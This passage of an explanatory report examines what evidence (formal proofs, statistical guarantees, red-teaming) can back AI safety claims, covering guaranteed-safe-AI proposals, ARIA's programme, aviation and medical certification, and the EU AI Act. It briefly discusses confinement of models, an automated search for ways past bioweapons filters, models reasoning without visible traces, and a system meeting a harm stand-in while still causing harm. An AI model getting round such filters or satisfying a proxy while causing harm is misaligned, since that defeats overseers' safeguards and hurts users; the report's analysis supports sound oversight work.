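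Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be deliberately conservative. The insulin gatekeeper uses a range wide enough to cover different patients instead of simulating the human body. For people's behaviour, they suggest that the model specify a set of possible actions and that the verifier check them all. The drawback is excessive caution. For example, the gatekeeper blocks a dose of three units even though it would leave a typical patient, whose glucose falls by 2 per unit, at a safe 6.

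A pessimistic world model can still leave something out, such as the hours insulin takes to act. If the chatbot recommends two units and then two more ten minutes later, the sensor still reads about 12 at the second dose. The gatekeeper does its arithmetic correctly both times and approves both doses. Together they could lower the patient's glucose by 12, which would be fatal.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest building the model's own unreliability into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of safety of at least

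(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and a patient takes 1,000 doses, the result is 90%, however good the proof. Somebody also has to establish ε, probably by random sampling, so the proof doesn't remove the need for statistics.

In an older objection, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worries that a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing physical theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This seems right, and regulators have more pressing concerns.

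Dalrymple and colleagues list, as one application, a system that would verify whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson responds that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls such biological modelling "so wildly past the state of the art" that it is hard to describe.

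A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it attacks the most ambitious version of the idea and ignores narrower ones. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. This looks much more feasible, because the machine can check each order against a list and a developer can prove that the check works. But a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones, and people fear that AI might help somebody design one.

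Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world. This doesn't quite follow for the kind of model a regulator needs, because the system's predictive knowledge may be spread across billions of weights where nobody can inspect it. The verifier also has to cover every plan, since an attacker needs only one to work.

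### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would be little use without a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is difficult to define for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted out of context, so checking that every image is real wouldn't prevent misinformation.

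Developers can use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system may satisfy the stand-in and still cause harm. The insulin specification sets only a lower limit on glucose, so a chatbot that never recommends insulin meets it, even though the patient would eventually die of high blood sugar.

One reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than each part. An engineer can require that a car not hit anything, even without a specification for detecting pedestrians. Another reply is to choose a condition stricter than necessary, such as forbidding the system to affect anything outside a narrow task. Both approaches work best when the harm is a measurable physical event. They help much less with a chatbot that advises people on their marriages, investments and symptoms.

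### Proofs from understanding a network

Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of extracting verified code from networks depends on interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested a related idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained tiny transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

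Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that means 16.8 million runs. Someone who understands the mechanism can write a shorter proof. The network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, so the proof only needs to bound how much the smaller numbers can interfere. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise, the many small deviations from the mechanism in the network's weights. Assuming the worst about each deviation gives a weak bound.

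Checking every input to a chatbot is infeasible, because with 100,000 possible words or word fragments in each position, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of length 1,000. Most requests to a chatbot also lack a known right answer, unlike the task of finding the largest number. General-purpose verifiers can handle somewhat larger transformers, but so far they have proved only local robustness, and only for small image classifiers with a few layers. Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because they multiply computed quantities together, which compounds the uncertainty in each.

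In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that interpretability had made more fundamental progress in a year than all of traditional neuroscience. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, which was one reason Anthropic's team changed its priorities. Another was that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. The team's newer tools can help detect bad behaviour, but they don't produce the full description of a mechanism that a proof like Gross's needs.

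### AI-written proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's other prediction, that AI would soon prove properties of programs much faster than people can, has held up far better. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), more than anyone would have paid people to write.

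The specifications were unusually easy to obtain. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), they came from existing fuzz tests, in which a program feeds a library many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. An automatic process turned these tests into formal requirements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash or corrupt memory, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

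Other requirements are harder to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks its intended rules without crashing, and notes that these rules are often implicit. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck because proofs have become easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the Anthropic results fit their view. AI can also draft specifications, but a proof checker can't determine whether a draft matches what people wanted, and someone who accepts a bad draft will get a valid proof of the wrong property.

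Claude's proofs are also about ordinary software. A proof that the program running a language model never corrupts memory does not limit the advice the model gives.

### What became of the UK's programme

The most direct attempt to carry out the guaranteed safe AI proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described nine teams that would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

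The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled its plan to fund a team to train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight security projects sharing £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices.

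ARIA explains the second change by saying that it had hoped companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and that it now considers this hope refuted. This matters for regulators because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems that run behind it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now wants to make society more resilient by using AI to verify important software and infrastructure.

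This is a sensible retreat from the original aim. Security has more ready-made specifications than most fields, and verified software has worked there before. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann accepts much of the critics' account of the remaining difficulty. As AI takes over the proving, people's trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and much of the programme's research aims to help people write and check them.

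Ammann, like Dickson, points out that someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it applies to the system they are dealing with. A chatbot's user cannot tell which model is answering. A regulator with inspection powers could compare the deployed weights and software with those in the proof, but would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

### What a developer could offer today

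No developer can currently prove that a large language model will never give dangerous advice, deceive a user or help an attacker. Nobody has a suitable specification for any of these behaviours, and no verifier could check the model against one. A developer can offer proofs about the components around the model, and weaker evidence about the model itself.

| Subject of the claim | Best evidence available | What it leaves open |
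|---|---|---|
| Software that confines the model | Proof | Hardware faults, wrong settings, and harm through permitted channels |
| A program that the model wrote | Proof | Whether the specification matches the program's purpose |
| Actions that pass through a gatekeeper | Proof, for narrow tasks | Anything missing from the world model |
| Answers to ordinary prompts | Statistical guarantee | Attackers, changes in use, and failures the judge misses |
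| Resistance to attackers | Red-teaming results | Attacks that nobody tried |

A proof is probably most useful for confinement, because the specification can be short. For example, it could state that the model's process can't open a network connection. Such a proof would have to cover the settings as well as the code, because a proof about the code alone wouldn't have prevented the configuration error behind the Claude incidents. Confinement also doesn't stop the model from sending harmful text to its own user, since the model is meant to send that user text.

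Evidence that AI systems can resist attackers is improving, but it does not amount to a guarantee. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an automated system that finds ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. A regulator could use this comparison to judge the automated search against a known group of people, but not to learn how many ways past the filters both missed.

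## What technical standards and safety regulators ask for

Regulators already have to rule on products that contain neural networks, and several have published descriptions of the evidence they expect. Engineering committees have written technical standards for the same purpose. These are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Nearly all of these texts let the applicant choose how well the network must perform, so two companies can follow the same text and claim very different levels of performance.

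### Proof in the ISO/IEC standards

In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a joint standard, number 24029-2, titled *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets the specification. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps performing well as conditions vary, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". A developer who follows this usage can't describe passing every test as a proof of robustness.

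In this method, an engineer writes a mathematical model that captures everything the network can do, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool to check whether the model meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, which correspond to a verifier's "holds", "violated" and "unknown". The modelling step is harder than it sounds, because a model that ignores rounding misses some of what the deployed network can do.

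The standard describes four properties that a developer might want to prove.

| Property | Example of a question | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the label stay "car" however the image rotates within 5 degrees? | The input domain and the expected output |
| Sensitivity | How far can a predicted temperature move if a sensor is off by 1%? | The input domain and the largest acceptable change |
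| Relevance | Do the wheels affect the label "car" more than the road does? | The expected order of importance, or a way to judge it |
| Reachability | Can an aircraft that follows the network's advice end up in a collision? | The starting states and a model of the surroundings |

A developer can also ask an open question about stability, such as how large a domain the property holds on. In the small example network that outputs the absolute value of x, if y may move by at most 0.1 from its value at x = 0.5, the largest allowed interval around 0.5 runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A regulator learns much more from an answer in this form than from "the network is stable", because it includes the limits.

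Relevance depends partly on opinion. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts may disagree about it, that a vote might settle the matter, and that two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable. A tool can compute which pixels matter most but can't prove that they are the right ones. Reachability comes closest to what a passenger cares about, because it covers many steps and includes the world outside the network. As with the insulin gatekeeper, the result is only as reliable as the model of that world, and it is a probability if the model includes chance.

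The standard sets no thresholds. It requires the developer to define the domain by clear attributes (ISO's "shall") but only recommends that the domain be sufficient for the network's task (ISO's "should"). A developer could therefore prove stability on a domain too narrow to be useful without breaking a requirement. ISO/IEC does warn that guarantees about local properties "do not extend to other samples in the dataset".

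The first part of the series, a 2021 technical report, surveys a wider range of methods, and the committee has also worked on a third part about statistical methods. ISO/IEC 42119-3, a broader draft titled *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which includes benchmarking, as "verification and validation analysis". A developer who had only run a benchmark could therefore truthfully report a verification and validation analysis, a term that sounds a lot like a proof.

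That draft went to a final vote in July 2025 and went back to the committee in October. A standards catalogue still listed it as unpublished in April 2026. The draft notes that 24029-2 recommends formal methods for certain safety-critical systems, as do three older standards for electronic safety systems, railway software and road vehicles.

### How aviation grades failures

Aviation regulators start from the consequences of a failure. Engineers give each function a level from A to E, and the level determines how much evidence the applicant must produce. For large airliners, each level also corresponds to a maximum failure rate. The last column applies the zero-failure formula to those rates.

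| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
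| E | None | No limit | None |

The rates exclude software faults, because nobody knew how to demonstrate such low rates for software. Regulators instead ask for evidence that the developers worked carefully. The main standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. For example, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, and at the higher levels their tests must exercise all the code.

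Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this approach works badly for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Test coverage, the share of the program that the tests exercise, also becomes nearly meaningless, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100%.

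### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with learning assurance, which extends the traditional approach to cover data and training. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting network must meet its requirements and generalise well enough to unseen data.

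Much of the evidence concerns how the network was developed. The applicant has to document where the data came from, keep the test data separate from the training data, and record every conversion between the trained network and the version on the aircraft. EASA warns that the old test set may no longer be valid if the developer changes the data or the training after a poor test result. This helps prevent developers from rerunning the same tests until a network passes.

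Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the aircraft's hardware and software must stay consistent with what the applicant validated, and that any change requires a new analysis. Repeating the accuracy tests on the aircraft's hardware would have exposed the networks that Szász and colleagues built to fail under particular rounding, but it might miss a fault that affects only a few inputs.

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network may do in operation than in development. It gives a classic formula that uses the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples that some network in the family could label in every possible way, and it measures how complicated the family is. With n training examples and a probability δ that the bound is false,

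gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

If d is 10,000, n is 60,000 and δ is 5%, the formula allows a gap of 64 percentage points. Reducing the gap to 5 points would take about 35 million examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. In the meantime, it suggests bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the network's complexity but require a large test set. The "generalisation bound" in an application will therefore probably be an ordinary statistical guarantee from a test sample.

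EASA leaves the acceptable levels for most measures to the applicant, because they depend on the use. A bound on average error can also be far too weak for an aircraft. Suppose a landing camera takes one image a second and the network misreads one in 10,000, independently each time. It will make a mistake about every three hours on average, whereas level C allows one major failure in 100,000 hours. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate occasional wrong readings, for instance by comparing each reading with earlier ones.

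### Where formal methods come in

EASA asks applicants to verify that the network is stable across its whole operating domain and robust in adverse conditions. Both objectives seem to cover every input, but the evidence EASA expects is mainly test cases, including snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says that, in current research, they appear limited to local evaluations.

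In its one worked suggestion, the developer uses a formal method, an optimisation program, to search for an input that causes the network to make a mistake, then adds that input to the training data. This is a sensible way to improve a network, but retraining produces a new one, for which the developer needs new evidence.

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace had already tried formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA, which they reported on in April 2023. They tested the methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance. The project showed that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, could help check the network's stability, robustness and some of its intended behaviour.

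A bearing estimator suits this kind of work because its inputs have physical meanings and engineers know roughly how the output should change with them. For example, more wear should never increase the estimated life. Even so, EASA and Collins concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks, and they recommended no particular tool.

In May 2022, before ForMuLA was finished, EASA also launched MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but that there are still no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. An applicant could therefore use a sound verifier, an unsound one or none, and would have to persuade EASA case by case.

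EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, an applicant should have to show less about a verifier if it produces a proof certificate that a small separate program checks.

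### The ceiling at level C

EASA initially accepts networks in airborne functions only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the limit is level D. EASA's reasons are that operators have little experience with the guidance and that nobody has worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

The arithmetic supports a limit of this kind. The simulator described earlier leaves out a weather condition that makes the network fail once in a million hours. That failure rate is a tenth of what level C allows but a thousand times what level A allows, so the simulator may be good enough for level C but can't show that the network meets level A.

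EASA's ceiling, however, applies whatever kind of evidence a developer has. Verifiers work best on small networks with a few physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu family. A complete proof about such a network, used for a level A function, would still fall outside what EASA accepts at first, while a developer with only good test results could apply at level D. This is defensible for now, because a proof about a network can leave out so much about the aircraft, but it gives companies little reason to invest in proofs.

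EASA also grades AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them under their oversight, and level 3 systems act with limited or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the letters, so a level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still have a high criticality if the pilot can't check the advice in time.

### From guidance to rules

Issue 2 is not binding by itself, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA can make Issue 2's objectives binding for a particular product by writing them into the conditions for certifying that product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this with the first applications.

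In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules). Comments closed on 12 August. A network that learns by trial and error in a simulator has no fixed set of labelled examples to sample from, so neither the formula above nor a bound from a labelled test set applies directly.

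Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

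In its September paper, EASA suggested questions that authorities could ask applicants, including how they verified the network's generalisation and robustness, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions. The questions include no numbers. EASA wants evidence proportionate to the risk, which is reasonable but leaves applicants unsure how much will be enough.

### The joint standard for aircraft

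Industry has been writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019 through a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment. Regulators also take part. If both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept the standard, applicants could prepare one set of evidence for both, as they already do with DO-178C.

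The standard was still unpublished in late October 2026, when the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The committee had earlier aimed for June. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft.

The draft covers only supervised learning that takes place before deployment, so it excludes networks that keep learning in flight. It also excludes functions more critical than level C. It does not cover human factors or information security, which includes much of the work of defending against attackers. The committee has set up separate groups for these two topics.

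For air traffic control and other ground systems, the draft joint standard is more permissive than Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper. These systems have their own software assurance levels, from 1 (the most critical) to 4. The draft allows neural networks at levels 2 to 4, while the Concept Paper excludes them at levels 1 and 2. A supplier could therefore follow the joint standard and still have a product that EASA would not initially accept.

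The slides also show that the traditional approach fits machine learning awkwardly. One states that a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Another equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements conflict if both describe the trained network, because a network that misreads one image in 10,000 can hardly be called correct. The most charitable reading is that the first is about whether the software correctly reproduces the trained network, and the second is about how often the trained network is right. A regulator should ask for separate evidence on each.

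### The FAA and one approved network

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many products, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual products. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for starting with less critical functions and using existing processes wherever they work. It limits the first approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" AI, which continues to change.

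The first worked example is a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the company deliberately chose a simple level D function. The compact network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, the conditions for its use, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then recorded the method of compliance they had agreed on in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a novel question in a particular project.

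Because the network imitates an existing algorithm, its developers could run that algorithm on as many inputs as they liked to get the expected answers, which most developers cannot do. This makes large test samples easy to produce, although they show only that the network agrees with the algorithm. The approval is a useful precedent for other networks that replace a known calculation, but a much weaker one for a network that recognises runways.

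The FAA has reservations about the joint standard because it concentrates on the development process and not on the finished artefact. It wants applicants to write requirements about characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- **Precision:** how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside and outside its intended domain.
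- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- **Confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good the outputs are.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input does.
- **Completeness of data:** whether the data cover the valid inputs.

This list is closer to an assurance claim than a process standard is. Expected error and confidence can together form a statistical guarantee, and a verifier could sometimes prove a limit on sensitivity. Behaviour outside the intended domain is the hardest item, because samples from normal operation provide little evidence about it. The FAA leaves the required values to each project, so this approach has no general threshold either. An approved issue paper settles the values for that project, but other applicants may have to argue them again.

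*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, expresses less confidence in existing processes and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. One strategy it examined is run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the network during flight and a simpler system can take over. The monitor may be easier to verify than the network because it only has to detect when the aircraft is approaching a limit.

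### Road vehicles

Standards for road vehicles rely mainly on structured arguments. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI safety in vehicles from development through use on the road. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to provide an assurance case that covers the whole vehicle and its use. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. An assurance case can combine proofs, statistics and test results, so a regulator can't tell from a claim to follow UL 4600 which of these supports the argument about the network. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) surveys methods for checking AI components and contains no mandatory requirements. All three documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer adopts them.

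### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more directly on statistics and does not require a proof about the network. Developers of diagnostic AI usually show how the device's results on a sample of patients compare with reference diagnoses from experts.

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to detect diabetic retinopathy (a disease that can cause blindness) without a doctor interpreting the images. The developer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Among the patients with usable results, it detected the disease in 173 (87.4%) of the 198 who had more than a mild form, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 82% to 91%.

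The FDA therefore authorised a device that had missed one in eight patients with the disease. This was reasonable because many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and a device in an ordinary clinic could find disease that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, so an imperfect test can pass if it improves on what patients have now. The federal rule for this type of device requires data on detection rates and false alarms but sets no threshold for either. A company can't legally sell such a device without authorisation, so it must provide this evidence even though the FDA's guidance documents aren't binding.

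When a developer retrains a network, the old evidence may no longer apply. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan covers the changes the developer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The developer can then release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests.

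This is one of the better answers to the problem of changing networks, because the developer commits to the test before knowing the result. But a loose test can still approve a model that falls short. Suppose a plan allows any update that detects the disease in at least 85% of 200 new patients who have it. A model that actually detects only 82% of cases would pass about 16% of the time. If the developer tried five such models, each on its own sample, the chance of at least one passing would be about 57%. A stricter plan would require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 85% and would limit the number of attempts.

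### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a different approach, which gathers evidence after the product is in use. In October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages: a physician approves all prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

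For an assumed weekly sample of 20, the table shows the error rate each stage could rule out if the physician found no errors.

| Evidence | Clean prescriptions | Error rate ruled out, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 100 | Above 3.0% |
| Second stage alone | 400 | Above 0.75% |
| Both stages together | 500 | Above 0.6% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | Above 13.9% |
| A year of weekly samples | 1,040 | Above 0.29% |

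The move to the second stage matters most for patients, because from then on a prescription can reach them before a physician has looked at it. Even if the system has made no errors by then, its true error rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400. The state has also limited the harm by restricting the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This excludes oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. Because the restriction largely rules out the worst outcomes, a 3% error rate may be tolerable here, though it would not be for a system that prescribed insulin.

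Rare harms could easily go undetected in the first two stages. If one prescription in 10,000 caused a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be 95%. The physician may also miss errors, particularly after approving dozens of sensible suggestions in a row. If the physician misses half of them at random, finding no errors in 100 prescriptions rules out only error rates above about 6%. Combining results from the stages makes sense only if the system stays the same and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

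Weekly samples are better at detecting large changes than small ones. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error 64% of the time, so the physician would probably notice within two or three weeks. If the update raised the rate to 1%, that chance would be 18%. Utah could make small increases much easier to detect by returning to physician review of every prescription for a while after each update.

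## What AI laws and proposed rules ask for

EASA and the FDA each judge a limited range of products. A general AI law has to cover recruitment software, face recognition and exam grading with the same provisions, so legislators have mostly used terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" instead of numerical thresholds. Developers can satisfy nearly all of these rules with test results, and they usually choose the tests. China does set pass rates for chatbots, but the developer still writes the test questions.

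### Accuracy and robustness in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing, and those that are safety components of products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The central requirement, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that these systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle.

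Article 15 contains no numbers. The provider (usually the developer) must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 describes the declared accuracy as a level against which the system has been tested and validated, so the legislators apparently expected tests. But a provider could declare a level after very little testing. Two providers could both declare 95% accuracy if one system got 95 of 100 random cases right and the other got 9,500 of 10,000 right. At 95% confidence, the first result supports a true accuracy of at least 89.8%, and the second supports at least 94.6%.

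The choice of metric can matter even more. If 1% of complaints are false, a system meant to detect them could label every complaint as true and be right 99% of the time, but it would find none of the false ones. The European Commission tried to address this when it requested technical standards to support the Act. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric.

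On robustness, Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A provider could therefore meet part of the requirement with evidence about a backup system instead of the network. That is reasonable if the backup works, since passengers and patients care whether the whole system works.

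A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", and these can include detecting and responding to attacks. A certificate of local robustness would be relevant, but so would a filter that has caught most attacks in red-teaming. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

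Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would be extremely demanding, because a provider can nearly always run one more test or try one more verifier. But elsewhere the Act tells providers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission explains "state of the art" as a developed stage of technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research.

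This definition probably rules out any demand for proofs about large language models. It is less clear whether it does so for a small network with a few physical inputs. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has described formal methods for neural networks since 2023, and verifiers solve many problems of this size. An authority could argue that running a verifier is now good practice, though a provider could answer that even EASA recommends no particular tool.

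### What a provider could submit

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into a list of practical checks, intended as a reference and not as a rule. It divides them into controls, such as documentation and governance, and tests, which it defines as empirical evaluations. The five tests for robustness and safety are stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data, injecting faults on purpose, red-teaming, and checking whether the model's confidence matches its performance. The two controls in that category are backup components and a way to hand over to a person, and none of these seven checks produces a proof.

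Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, asks for more in its guide to the robustness requirements. It accepts statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a mix of them, and lets the provider choose the most appropriate metric. It also wants providers to verify both local robustness and global robustness, which it describes as guarantees that hold over all possible inputs in a specified range. It expects this only as far as the state of the art for the type of model allows, and few providers of large networks could verify both.

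AESIA asks for much less in its worked examples. In one, the provider of a system that detects false complaints replaces 5% of the words in each test complaint at random and checks how much the system's response changes. A 200-word complaint would get ten replacements, and with 1,000 substitute words to choose from, there are more than 10⁴⁶ possible variants. If the provider tried 300 random variants of one complaint and the label never changed, it could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such variants would change the label. This would be a sound statistical guarantee about random edits to that complaint, but it would not cover edits by a person who chooses the ten words carefully.

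For the same system, AESIA suggests what it calls an incomplete formal method. The provider builds a function from word frequencies that gives the right answer for a control group of complaints, then compares the AI system's predictions with the function's. This is empirical evidence, because it covers only the complaints used in the comparison. In the guide's other example, a system that helps decide promotions, the provider finds that no suitable formal method exists and uses statistical and empirical methods instead.

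The guide's English version also blurs ISO/IEC's distinction between demonstrating robustness statistically and proving it formally. AESIA writes that "to test it requires some form of formal analysis", probably because the Spanish verb *probar* can mean either "prove" or "test". AESIA also defines "verification" broadly, as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Its examples include a step-by-step walkthrough of the program, so a provider who claims to have verified a system may mean only that engineers read through the code together.

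Some of the advice is stricter than anything in Article 15. AESIA advises providers to validate a system on hardware that matches the final set-up, including its numerical precision. That would catch some of the rounding problems that a proof about exact arithmetic misses.

### Self-assessment and outside checks

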